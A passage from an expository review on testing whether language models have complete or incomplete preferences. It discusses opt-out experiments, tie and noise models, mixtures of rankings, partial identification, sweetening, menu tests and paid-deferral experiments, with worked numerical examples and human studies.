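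Anthropic computed Elo ratings from 75 rounds of choices and used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a zero point. This put 87.2% of the harmful tasks below zero, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. In a separate experiment with 850 simulated users, Claude could end the conversation at any time. It did so most often in categories such as requests for harmful content and rarely in ordinary ones such as coding. The two experiments agree well, so the ratings are less likely to be only an effect of the pairwise format.

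Choosing an opt-out differs from refusing the question, because a model that picks "do nothing" over a task has expressed a preference for doing nothing. That preference can also help rank tasks against each other. If the model prefers task x to doing nothing, and doing nothing to task y, transitivity implies that it prefers x to y. Based on Anthropic's percentages, doing nothing ranks between the two tasks in about 80% of the pairs that contain one harmful and one positive task.

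If the model would rather do nothing than carry out either of two harmful tasks, both tasks fall on the same side of the opt-out, which then doesn't show whether the model ranks one above the other. When those two tasks are paired, the model isn't offered an opt-out and must pick one or refuse. The Elo ratings don't show this either, because any single score ranks every pair, whether or not the model has a preference.

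Counting opt-outs also misses gaps between attractive options. The graduate who is torn between the insurer and the museum would take either job over unemployment. If the third option is to have no job, she will never choose it, and the researcher will not detect her gap. She needs a way to decline the comparison without giving up both jobs, so a test of completeness would have to offer two separate answers, one for "I would rather do neither" and one for "I can't rank these".

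## Counting unclear answers as indifference, noise or gaps

Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 pairs of outcomes, many times each and in both orders, and lets it answer "no preference" or "depends". The replies fall into five groups:

- On 55 pairs, the model's choice follows the content.
- On 15 pairs, it is locked to one position.
- On 12 pairs, it answers "no preference".
- On 10 pairs, it answers "depends".
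- On 8 pairs, it refuses.

The share of pairs that the model can compare then depends on how the researcher counts the 45 unclear ones:

| Treatment of the unclear pairs | Completeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 count as indifference | 100% | 100% |
| The 30 abstentions are dropped, and the locked pairs count as noise around a ranking | 100% | 70% |
| "No preference" counts as indifference, "depends" and refusals count as gaps, and the locked pairs stay open | 67% to 82% | 100% |
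| All 45 count as gaps | 55% | 100% |

The range of 67% to 82% depends on taking the refusals and the ambiguous "no preference" answers at face value. The lower end counts the 55 clear pairs and the 12 ties, and the upper end adds the 15 locked pairs. If the researcher leaves the other 45 pairs open, the range is 55% to 100%.

The choice of treatment can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model decides 60 pairs by content and answers "depends" on the other 40. If all unclear answers count as gaps, the second model is more complete than the first, at 60% against 55%. Under the compromise, it is less complete, at 60% against at least 67%. A claim that completeness rises with capability therefore needs to hold under more than one treatment.

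### Indifference and the tie model

If unclear answers come from indifference, they should mostly occur between options that the model ranks close together. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson proposed a model of ties that makes this precise. Each option has a strength, a positive number that is higher the more the agent likes the option. For two options with strengths a and b, the probability of a tie is

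P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)),

and the agent chooses the option with strength a with probability a / (a + b + ν√(ab)). The number ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how readily the agent declares a tie. If ν is zero, it never does. If ν is 2, the formula gives the following:

| Ratio of strengths | Tie | Stronger option chosen | Weaker option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
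| 4 to 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 100 to 1 | 17% | 83% | 1% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 2% | 98% | 0.01% |

The formula also implies that ν equals the share of ties divided by the square root of the product of the two choice shares, so researchers can check the model one pair at a time. Suppose a language model answers "no preference" on half the draws about a parrot and a kayak, and splits the rest evenly. Then ν is 0.5/√(0.25 × 0.25) = 2. On another pair, it answers "no preference" on half the draws but chooses one option on 48% and the other on 2%, so ν is 0.5/√(0.48 × 0.02), or about 5.1. With ν at 2, a pair this lopsided should produce ties on only about 28% of draws. If many pairs look like this one, closeness in the ranking can't explain the neutral answers.

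In the 100-pair example, the researcher could estimate the options' strengths from the 55 clear pairs, then see whether the two options in each of the 12 "no preference" pairs are close together on that scale. She should check the "depends" answers and the refusals separately. Refusals often depend on the subject of the question, such as harmful tasks, and may be just as common when the options are far apart on the scale.

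She would probably also need a different ν for each topic. GPT-4o always answered "No preference" when comparing lives in different countries, which no finite ν can produce, but it almost never gave a neutral answer about kidney patients.

A good fit would still not show that the options are exactly equal. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) quotes Peter Fishburn's example of someone who likes her coffee black. She may not care whether a cup contains no sugar or one grain, or one grain or two, and so on, but she prefers no sugar to a thousand grains. If each "no preference" meant an exact tie, transitivity would make her indifferent between no sugar and a thousand grains. She may well have a complete ranking and report a tie whenever two cups are too similar. Counting her preferences as complete would then be correct, even though her "no preference" answers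 don't mean that the cups are equal.

Closeness doesn't rule out a gap either. Beresteanu and Rigotti describe an agent's preferences by giving each option a lower and an upper utility. The agent prefers x to y only if the lower utility of x exceeds the upper utility of y. If the utility intervals of x and y overlap but aren't identical, the agent has a gap between them.

Suppose the parrot's interval runs from 5 to 8, the kayak's from 4 to 6, and an essay's from 1 to 3. The agent prefers both the parrot and the kayak to the essay but can't rank the parrot against the kayak. Its gaps occur mostly between options with similar utilities, so Davidson's formula could fit its neutral answers quite well. Frequent abstention between close options therefore doesn't count against gaps, although frequent abstention between distant options does count against indifference.

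### Noise around a single ranking

An unclear answer may also come from a model that does rank the two options but sometimes answers at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, includes a simple formula for this. With probability α the model tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it chooses according to its scores:

p = α/2 + (1 − α)σ(Δ).

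Here Δ is the difference between the two options' scores, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for position bias. The researchers added the coin toss because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, and may say they are picking at random. But they discarded every reply that didn't name one of the two options, so their α can cover only refusals that still end in a choice.

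The choice frequency for a single pair isn't enough to tell random answers from a weak preference. If a model answers at random on 40% of draws (α = 0.4) and has a clear preference on the rest (Δ = 2), then p = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73. If a model never answers at random (α = 0) and its preference is about half as strong (Δ = 0.99), p is also 0.73.

Other pairs can help distinguish the two models if α is the same for all pairs. Suppose both models choose the parrot over the kayak 73% of the time and the kayak over the essay 73% of the time. The score differences add up, so Δ for the parrot and the essay is 4 in the model that guesses and 1.98 in the one that doesn't. The model that guesses should choose the parrot over the essay about 79% of the time, and the other about 88%. A model that guesses on 40% of draws can't choose an option more than 80% of the time, however strongly it prefers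 that option.

This doesn't work if α varies from pair to pair, and a model is most likely to guess more often on the unclear pairs. The formula gives a locked pair a choice frequency of 0.5 if Δ is zero, which is indifference, or if α is 1, which could hide a preference of any strength. Both explanations assume that Δ exists, so when the researcher in the 100-pair example counts the locked pairs as noise, she is assuming that the model can compare them.

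### Testing whether one ranking is enough

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether a single ranking with noise can explain the choices of real models. They used seven open models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading systems. Each model completed four tasks, and each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs:

- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life
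- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment

The researchers presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings, and labelled the options with random letters.

The test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it chooses x over z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. For example, a model that chooses the parrot over the kayak 70% of the time and the kayak over the essay 80% of the time must choose the parrot over the essay at least 80% of the time. If it chooses the parrot over the essay only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

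Sampling alone will produce some shortfalls, so the researchers needed a baseline. They ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve in which the choice frequency rises with the difference between two items' averages. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve and compared the average shortfall in the real data with the average shortfalls in the simulated data.

The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case, including when each wording and order was analysed separately. Across the 27 combinations of model and task listed, the excess ranges from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine, with a median of about 3 points. The smallest values deserve little weight, because the baseline relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

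Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain these choices, whatever the form of the noise. They state that all random utility models, including Thurstonian ones, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true if the noise has the same distribution for every option. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, and a model of that kind can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

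Suppose x, y and z have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15, 1 and 1. The Thurstonian formula gives

- P(x over y) = Φ(1/√16) = 0.60
- P(y over z) = Φ(1/√2) = 0.76
- P(x over z) = Φ(2/√16) = 0.69.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 0.76. The figure is lower because the score of x fluctuates so much that even a comparison with a much worse option is uncertain. Yet this agent has a single, complete ranking by average score. Failing the test is therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise across options, but not against the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

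Unequal variances can't produce a cycle, because in any Thurstonian model the option with the higher average score wins more than half the time, and the averages form a single order. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tends to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If those frequencies are reliable, no choice of variances can explain them. But this is one of 19,600 possible triples for the task, and sampling will produce some apparent cycles by chance. Comparing the total number of cycles with the number expected by chance would be a better test of the more flexible model.

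### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. Each ranking has its own scores, its own α and a weight that determines how often the model uses it. The combined choices can contain cycles even though no single ranking does.

Suppose the graduate is now choosing between an insurer, a museum and a school, and thinks about only one consideration at a time. From best to worst, she ranks them insurer, museum, school on pay; museum, school, insurer on interest; and school, insurer, museum on commute. If she thinks about each consideration a third of the time, she chooses the insurer over the museum, the museum over the school, and the school over the insurer, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, with considerations in place of voters.

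The researchers allowed up to five rankings and estimated how many each model effectively used on each task. The estimate is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. It was clearly above 1 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, although the fitting procedure had technical problems in four of those. On the Moral Machine, the estimate ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

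They also predicted the choices on held-out pairs, a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture of rankings did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. This makes it less likely that the extra rankings merely fit random variation. But both single-ranking models in the comparison had the same noise for every option, and a Thurstonian model with unequal variances might have reduced the difference.

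In the other nine combinations, the mixture settled on essentially one ranking, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ranking there too. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, for example, the estimate is 1.00 and the excess shortfall is 7.7 points, one of the larger ones. A single ranking with this kind of noise can't produce such shortfalls, so something other than multiple rankings must explain them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

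### Why a mixture does not prove a gap

A mixture of rankings resembles the set of utility functions that represents incomplete preferences, but it is unsafe to apply the same unanimity rule to the fitted rankings and count every pair on which they disagree as a gap.

The same mixture can describe a group of people who each have complete preferences. Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to human answers from the Moral Machine and found three rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, spares doctors and executives at their expense, and the third has no obvious relation to the first. The pooled answers can't show whether each respondent was torn between these views or different people held different ones, though the second is at least as plausible. A language model might also adopt one complete ranking on one draw and another on the next,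 as a person's preferences can change with her mood.

The wording of the prompt could cause such a switch. Two of the four wordings for the joke task told the model it was a comedian, and the main analysis pooled all four. If a model ranks jokes one way as a comedian and another way as itself, the pooled data mix two rankings, each of which may be complete.

The factual tasks also show that confusion can produce the same statistical pattern as a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B appears to use about three rankings of US cities by population. Denver, the nineteenth largest city in the country, comes third in two of them and forty-first in the one with the most weight. City populations can always be compared, so this disagreement reflects the model's confusion about Denver. The jokes and moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the same pattern there could come from either confusion or a conflict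 of values.

A count of gaps would also depend heavily on the number of rankings. Two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs, three on a quarter, and five on about 6%. Real rankings are rarely unrelated, but adding one cannot increase the number of pairs on which all of them agree. A researcher who allowed more rankings would therefore tend to find more gaps in the same data. She could require a minimum weight for each ranking, but the measured completeness would then depend on that minimum.

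Finally, the data contain only choices. The people who rated the jokes could answer "neither funnier", but the researchers kept only their definite ratings. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about gaps. They write that models behave as if they had several preference orderings, and leave open what happens inside the models.

### How a gap can look like error

Counting unclear answers as noise is also risky, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can make choices that look noisy without making any mistakes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show how this can happen when a person has to choose between an AI system's answers. Developers train models on such choices and usually don't let people say that two answers are incomparable.

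The person in their argument has two utility functions. When she must choose between options on which the functions disagree, she takes a weighted average of the two. The weight is close to some typical value t, but it varies a little from one choice to the next. Let d₁ be the lead of option x over option y on the first function and d₂ its lead on the second. The probability that she chooses x is then approximately

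Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where τ measures how much the weight varies.

For the graduate, the insurance job leads the museum job by 4 on pay and trails it by 5 on interest. If she usually gives the two functions equal weight and τ is 0.1, the formula gives Φ(−0.5/0.9), or about 0.29, so she takes the insurance job about 29% of the time and the museum job about 71%.

Now suppose another job trails the museum job by 0.5 on both functions. Its average disadvantage is the same as the insurance job's, but both functions favor the museum job, so she always takes it however the weight varies. Someone who assumed a single utility function with equal noise would expect her to choose the museum job equally often in both pairs. They would conclude that she makes many errors on one pair and none on the other, although she never chooses an option that both functions rank lower.

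Benavoli and colleagues warn that an AI assistant could mistake gaps in a person's preferences for errors in her choices. They analyse a game in which an assistant learns a person's preferences from her choices and then either acts, does nothing or lets her decide. If the assistant is certain about her utilities and believes that she makes errors, letting her decide is never its best option. A rational person with gaps would therefore lose control over the decision because the question did not let her report them. If she can say that two options are incomparable, letting her decide is again at least as defensible as the alternatives.

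The argument is mathematical, and it assumes a way of choosing without giving evidence that people or language models choose that way. But it suggests that if gaps cause the apparent noise, the noise should be greatest on pairs where important considerations conflict, such as when one job pays much more but is much less interesting. A single α for all pairs does not predict this pattern. Finding it wouldn't prove that gaps are the cause, because those pairs may be harder to evaluate, and a model with a complete ranking could make more mistakes on them.

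If the graduate's weight hardly varies (τ = 0.01), the formula gives Φ(−5.6), which is almost zero. She then takes the museum job practically every time, and her gap is as hard to detect as when she settles every hard case by pay. The mixture of rankings differs from Benavoli and colleagues' approach mainly in that the weight jumps between extremes, so she considers only pay on one occasion and only interest on another.

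### What choices alone can establish

Since the same choices are compatible with many explanations, one could look for all the figures consistent with the data instead of a single figure, which economists call partial identification. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply it to populations of people whose options each have a lower and an upper utility. They assume only that nobody chooses an option when another is strictly better, and make no assumption about how people choose when they have a gap.

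Suppose 70% of people choose x and 30% choose y. Everyone who strictly prefers an option must be among those who chose it, but any number of people may have had a gap and picked an option for some other reason. The share of people who strictly prefer x is therefore between 0% and 70%, the share who strictly prefer y is between 0% and 30%, and the share with a gap is between 0% and 100%.

The same reasoning applies to a language model if each draw takes the place of a person. It also casts doubt on the lowest completeness figure in the 100-pair example, 55%. That figure counts all unclear answers as gaps, but still assumes that the model has a preference wherever its choice follows the content. If the model might be settling gaps by a consistent rule on those pairs too, its choices alone can't establish a lower limit on completeness.

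Beresteanu and Rigotti can narrow the range if something affects people's choices without affecting their preferences. Their example is the order of names on the ballot in Ohio's 2018 Supreme Court elections. The ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, and the order rotated from one precinct to the next. In Lorain County, Michael Donnelly received an estimated 67.5% of the vote where his name came first and 64.9% where it came second.

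At most 64.9% of these voters strictly preferred Donnelly, since that is the share he received when his name came second. At most 32.5% strictly preferred his opponent, who received that share when Donnelly's name came first. At least 2.6% therefore preferred neither, and in the other race at least 3.3% did. Beresteanu and Rigotti treat these estimates as exact and leave statistical uncertainty to future work, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring how many voters had gaps in their preferences.

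Many voters also skipped these races after going to the polls. About 25% abstained in Donnelly's race, while fewer than 2% did so in the race for governor. What this implies depends on why they abstained:

- If all of them were unable to rank the candidates, at least 27% of everyone who went to the polls had no strict preference.
- If they had the same mix of preferences as those who voted, the minimum is 2.6%.
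- If nothing is known about them, it is 2.0%.

Dropping the 30 abstentions in the 100-pair example amounts to making the middle assumption. Beresteanu and Rigotti find the first assumption plausible for these judicial races because the voters had already made the effort to go to the polls. That assumption is less plausible for a language model, which may abstain because its developers trained it to.

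Researchers who swap the order of the options already have the equivalent of a rotating ballot. Suppose a model chooses the parrot on 90% of draws when it comes first and on 70% when it comes second. By the same argument, the model strictly prefers the parrot on at most 70% of draws and the other option on at most 10%, so it has no strict preference on at least 20%. On a fully locked pair, the two frequencies are 100% and 0%, so the model has no strict preference on any draw. All 15 locked pairs would therefore count as gaps, and the compromise range of 67% to 82% would shrink to 67%.

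That conclusion depends on three assumptions that are harder to defend for language models than for voters. One is that the order of the options doesn't affect preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that the method can allow for small order effects, since any change in preferences can be subtracted from the minimum. Another is that exact indifference practically never occurs, but Mazeika and colleagues explain position-locked answers as indifference. If indifference is possible, a position-locked answer shows only that the model has no strict preference, not that it has a gap in its preferences.

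The last assumption is that an agent never chooses an option it considers strictly worse. A model with a strong enough habit of choosing a particular letter violates this assumption. The researcher can't classify the 15 locked pairs without ruling out both indifference and such a habit.

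## Tests that separate indifference from a gap

Choice frequencies on a single pair can't show whether a model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, because both can produce an even split. The two lead to different behaviour when the researcher improves one option slightly, compares both options with a third, or penalizes the chooser for putting off the decision.

### Sweetening one option

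Sweetening turns the graduate's 100-dollar raise into an experiment with three steps:

1. Offer A against B many times, in both orders, and continue if the model chooses each about half the time.
2. Make a slightly better version of A, A+, and offer it against A. If the model doesn't choose A+ more often, it hasn't noticed the improvement or doesn't value it, and the test stops here.
3. Offer A+ against B. A model that was indifferent between A and B should now choose A+ about as often as it did in step 2. If it has a gap, its choices may hardly move.

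Suppose an agent chooses an option with frequency σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is how much more the agent values that option than the alternative. If the agent is indifferent between two options, an improvement that raises the value of one by 0.5 also raises Δ from 0 to 0.5, so the agent chooses the improved option 62% of the time instead of 50%.

Now suppose an agent switches evenly between two rankings, as in the mixture model, with one putting A ahead of B by 4 and the other putting B ahead by 4. After the improvement, the agent chooses A+ over B with probability σ(4.5) = 0.989 under the first ranking and σ(−3.5) = 0.029 under the second. These average to 0.51, so the choice against B stays nearly even. But the agent chooses A+ over the original A 62% of the time, because both rankings put A+ ahead by 0.5.

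The size of the improvement makes a large difference to how easy the two agents are to tell apart:

| Value of the improvement | A+ over B, indifferent agent | A+ over B, agent with two opposed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 20 draws, chance alone typically moves a frequency near 0.5 by about 0.11, which is as large as the difference between the agents when the improvement is 0.5. A researcher would need several hundred draws to see that difference clearly. When the improvement is 2, the difference is 0.32, and 20 draws are usually enough. An improvement of 8 is so large that it determines the choice under both rankings, and the test no longer detects a difference between the agents. A good improvement is therefore large compared with the noise but small compared with the disagreement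 between the rankings. Since nobody knows the size of that disagreement in advance, it makes sense to try several improvements.

Sweetening B in a separate comparison also helps. Suppose the model slightly prefers B and chooses A 38% of the time, which can easily pass for an even split in 20 draws. Improving A by 0.5 then raises A's frequency to 50%, so the improvement appears to have had no effect. But improving B by the same amount would raise B's frequency from 62% to 73%. For the agent with two opposed rankings, neither improvement changes the frequencies much.

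A model's choice may stay the same under both improvements for reasons other than a gap. The model might choose at random on most draws when a comparison is hard. If it did so 90% of the time, an indifferent model would choose A+ over B 51% of the time, the same as the torn agent. Larger improvements may reveal this, because such a model can't choose the improved option more than 55% of the time unless it chooses at random less often as the options move apart, which it might well do. Alternatively, the model might switch between complete rankings from one draw to the next. Asking it to compare A with B, A+ with B and B+ with A in one conversation would help test this, since a model with a single ranking for that conversation should keep choosing the same side. However, a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them just to be consistent.

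### Why 3,100 dollars would be informative

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, it answered "A" whichever option came first. The other sums they tried, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, are too far from 3,000 to show whether the model was indifferent or had a gap in its preferences.

An offer of 3,100 dollars would distinguish indifference from a gap. An indifferent model should now take the money in both orders, while a model with a gap could keep answering "A". If the model reliably chooses 3,100 dollars over 3,000, also offering 3,200 would rule out a fixed threshold for noticing differences. Further offers could then measure the width of the gap by finding the range over which the answer doesn't change.

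But an answer that follows position also stays the same when the money increases, so the researcher has to rule out a position lock first. Suppose a model is exactly indifferent at 3,000 dollars, has a bias of β = 5 towards "A", and values the extra 100 dollars at 0.5. With the extra 100 dollars, it takes the money with probability σ(5.5) = 0.996 when the money comes first and 1 − σ(4.5) = 0.011 when it comes second. The average is 0.503, so its choices change even less than the torn agent's, although it has no gap.

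If the researcher can see the model's internal scores, she can subtract the bias and recover the 0.5. Otherwise, she can use the model's choice between 3,100 and 3,000 dollars to check the size of the bias. If the model picks the larger sum in both orders, 100 dollars outweighs the bias in that comparison. A bias of the same size couldn't keep the answer at "A" after 100 dollars is added to one side of an exact tie. This argument fails if the bias is stronger when the options are harder to compare, which the evidence on position bias gives some reason to suspect. It is safer to find a format in which the model doesn't lock on this pair, perhaps with reasoning enabled, and run the sweetening test there.

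### Sweetening also assumes transitivity

Suppose the lock is gone, the model clearly prefers 3,100 dollars to 3,000, and it has no strict preference between the car and either sum. This doesn't show that its preferences are incomplete. Someone who insists on completeness can say that the model is indifferent between the car and each sum, which would make its preferences complete but not transitive.

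*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects to the philosophical version of the argument on the grounds that sweetening gives a reason to reject completeness only to someone who has a separate reason to keep transitivity. Someone who starts from completeness can reject transitivity instead. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which small changes to an option reveal incompleteness.

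For people, one can reply that transitivity is the more compelling of the two axioms, but that reply is about how an agent should choose. A researcher describing a language model needs to know how it actually chooses, so she should look for cycles among the same options before she reads a stuck choice as a gap in the model's preferences. Cycles were rare in the large models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, which supports that reading, although a later experiment with improved options found many more inconsistencies.

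### Comparing both options with a third

By Mandler's criterion, an agent that is indifferent between two options can substitute one for the other in any comparison, but this need not hold if the agent has a gap in its preferences between them. Eliaz and Ok built a test on this difference in 2006. Gerasimou describes how it works when a person can pick several options from a menu. The test assumes she picks every option that nothing else on the menu beats.

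Applied to the graduate's jobs, it goes as follows:

- Offered the insurance job and the museum job, she picks both. She would do this whether she was indifferent or had a gap.
- The researcher adds the insurance job with the raise. If the graduate was indifferent, the new offer beats both old ones and she rejects both. If she has a gap, she rejects the ordinary insurance job but still picks the museum job.
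- The researcher replaces that offer with an improved museum job. If the graduate has a gap, she now rejects the ordinary museum job and still picks the insurance job.

With a gap, then, she may pick either job and reject the other, depending on the menu, whereas with indifference she always picks or rejects the two together.

Gerasimou warns that this test isn't robust, because a person who picks every unbeaten option reveals only her strict preferences. If she picks or rejects two options together on every menu, she may be indifferent, or she may have a gap in her preferences that the available options don't reveal. Suppose there are three options, she is indifferent between two of them, and she can't compare the third with either. She has no strict preferences, so she picks everything, as someone indifferent between all three would. This problem is less common with more options. Among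 the incomplete rankings with at least one tie, the share that satisfy Eliaz and Ok's condition for the test rises from none with three options to 64% with four and 83% with seven.

Language models usually pick one option at a time, so a researcher would compare how often they choose each option. If a model is indifferent between x and y, and the noise is the same for all options, it should choose x over z as often as it chooses y over z, for every third option z.

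Suppose the agent with two opposed rankings scores x at 4 and y at 0 in one ranking, and x at 0 and y at 4 in the other. The third option is slightly worse than x, with scores of 3 and −1. The agent chooses x over the third option 73% of the time, because x scores 1 point higher in both rankings. It chooses y over the third option only 52% of the time, because y scores 3 points lower in one ranking and 5 points higher in the other. This difference shows that x and y aren't interchangeable.

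If both rankings give the third option, z, a score of 1, the agent chooses x over z 61% of the time and y over z just as often, so the test does not detect the conflict. The most informative third options resemble either x or y more than the other.

The test should also include an option, z, that is clearly worse than both. A model with a single ranking could show the same pattern if its score for y fluctuated wildly, because all its choices involving y would then be close to even. Such a model would often choose z over y. The agent with two rankings would rarely do so, because both of its rankings put y far ahead of z. If z scores −4 in both, the agent chooses y about 99% of the time.

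Researchers could run this test on forced-choice data they already have, but the data may be too thin. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, each outcome appeared in only about 36 pairs. If the pairs were random, any two outcomes would have been compared with just two or three of the same alternatives. The study sampled close pairs more often, which may raise that number, but a proper test would choose the third options on purpose.

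### Paying to put off the choice

Someone who is exactly indifferent between two options loses nothing by taking either, so she has no reason to pay to avoid the choice. Someone with a gap in her preferences may be willing to pay a little for more time or to avoid committing herself. Gerasimou had earlier proposed using this difference to tell the two apart.

This test assumes that the chooser picks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and defers if no option is. Two options are equal if, as before, she always picks or rejects them together, and if she sometimes picks them. There is a gap between them if she never picks either one while both are available. Unlike the menu test, this one can't confuse indifference with a gap, because replacing a tie with a gap would change whether she defers.

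The gift-card study described earlier, in which 138 people had to pick at least one bundle from each menu, was one half of a larger experiment. In the other half, 135 people saw the same 50 menus of two, three or four bundles but could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Everyone started with £2.40 in cash. At the end, the computer drew one menu at random for each person, and the person received a bundle from it. The cash payment depended on what she had done there:

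- If she had picked one or more bundles and now took one of them, she kept the full £2.40.
- If she had deferred, she chose now and kept £2.10.
- If she had picked some bundles but now wanted a different one, she could take it but kept only £1.20.
- If she had picked everything on the menu, she received one of the bundles at random and kept the full £2.40.

Deferring cost 30 pence, with a 1 in 50 chance that the menu would count. Changing one's mind cost £1.20, so for someone who would always switch if she later wanted a different bundle, deferring was worth its price once the chance of switching exceeded one in four. These incentives reward people who know they are unsure, while someone who is simply indifferent can pick everything for free.

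About half of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on 7.4% of all menus. They deferred most often on pairs, at 12%. The comparison with the forced group suggests what deferral replaced:

| Response to a pair of bundles | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Picked both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Deferred | – | 12.0% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the deferrals came from people who would have picked a single bundle if they had to. In a forced-choice study, those picks would have looked like strict preferences. (The groups took part at different times between 2019 and 2021, so some of the difference may have another cause.)

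People who could defer also chose more consistently. Excluding the menus where they deferred, 13% of them made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 4% of people who couldn't defer. Leaving out hard menus makes consistency easier to achieve, but simulated people who chose at random from the same menus almost never achieved it. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), which reports earlier experiments of this kind, found that most people who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly because they sometimes hesitated, rather than because their actual choices conflicted.

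Gerasimou then asked which of three models best explained each person's choices: utility maximisation with a complete ranking, a model in which people with gaps pick any unbeaten option, and a model in which people with gaps defer. A model counted as a good explanation if it failed to match at most 5 of the person's 50 decisions. Earlier versions of the analysis allowed 15, and tightening the limit cut the number of apparent utility maximisers in the forced group from 100 to 61. Among the people who could defer, utility maximisation was the best explanation for 30, picking any unbeaten option for 7, and deferring for 37. Thirty of those 37 people had both ties and gaps, so this experiment could distinguish the two within one person's preferences.

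*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports that, across both groups, a model with a complete ranking best fits 33% of people and one with incomplete preferences best fits 22%. None of the models fits the other 45% well.

Some of these gaps may have been temporary. Gerasimou analysed the first 25 decisions separately from the second 25. Of the 74 people in the deferral group whose choices a model explained well, 17 had moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, while 8 had moved the other way. Someone who hasn't yet worked out her ranking has a good reason to pay for more time, so deferral may reflect unfinished thinking as well as lasting gaps.

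Adapting the test to language models raises two problems. First, the penalty for deferring must matter to the model, and a small sum of imaginary money may not. A researcher could instead make deferral slightly worsen whatever outcome the model is trying to achieve, such as its score on a task. Second, training may have taught the model to hand decisions to its user, whatever the options are. Researchers could check for this by offering the model two identical options, or a good option and an obviously worse one. If it accepts a penalty to defer in either case, its deferrals elsewhere are weak evidence of gaps.

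Deferral can be evidence of a gap in a model's preferences, but the absence of deferral isn't evidence of a complete ranking. A model with gaps may instead pick any option it doesn't rank below another, or follow a habit.

### Where people report gaps

Nielsen and Rigotti also report that their subjects said they couldn't rank the gambles in about 3% of answers. Subjects gave this answer more often when the gambles were relatively "far apart", and they took longest to respond when they gave it.

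The distance between the gambles helps distinguish a gap from a near-tie. If "I don't know" just meant that two gambles were too similar to rank, people should have said it most often about similar gambles. A gap is more likely when each option has a large advantage of a different kind. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that "I don't know" answers followed a different pattern from reports of indifference.

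Response times are a weaker guide. In Gerasimou's experiment, deferring on a pair took 6.2 seconds on average, hardly longer than picking one bundle (6.0 seconds) and less than picking both (7.9 seconds). On menus of four, deferring took 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.0 for picking one bundle. Part of that difference may be scrolling time, since the deferral option always came last. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be the length of its reasoning, which might also increase when a description is long or a calculation is difficult.

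Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects could be unsure of the odds as well as of their own attitude to risk, but uncertainty about the odds mattered little. Of the subjects who were certain of the odds, 36% reported at least one gap, compared with 43% of those who weren't. When the researchers gave other subjects the exact odds, the same share reported a gap. Explaining the options more fully may therefore not remove the gaps, and a language model given every missing detail could likewise still give some "I can't compare them" answers.

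### Conflict and indifference

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) offer an explanation for why it might be hard to choose between two options. They suppose that a person judges by several priorities, each of which ranks the possibilities completely. In their example, a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups, and a decision rule must determine which to spare. One priority might be to save as many people as possible, and another to save one's family.

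Flanigan and Si call it conflict when priorities strongly support opposite answers, as in a choice between a person's mother and 1,000 strangers. They call it indifference when no priority supports either answer, as in a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag.

Sweetening distinguishes their examples. Adding a ten-dollar note to the plastic bag makes that choice easy, but adding one more stranger to the 1,000 leaves the person torn between saving them and saving her mother. The extra life does matter to her, because she would save 1,001 strangers rather than 1,000 if her mother weren't involved.

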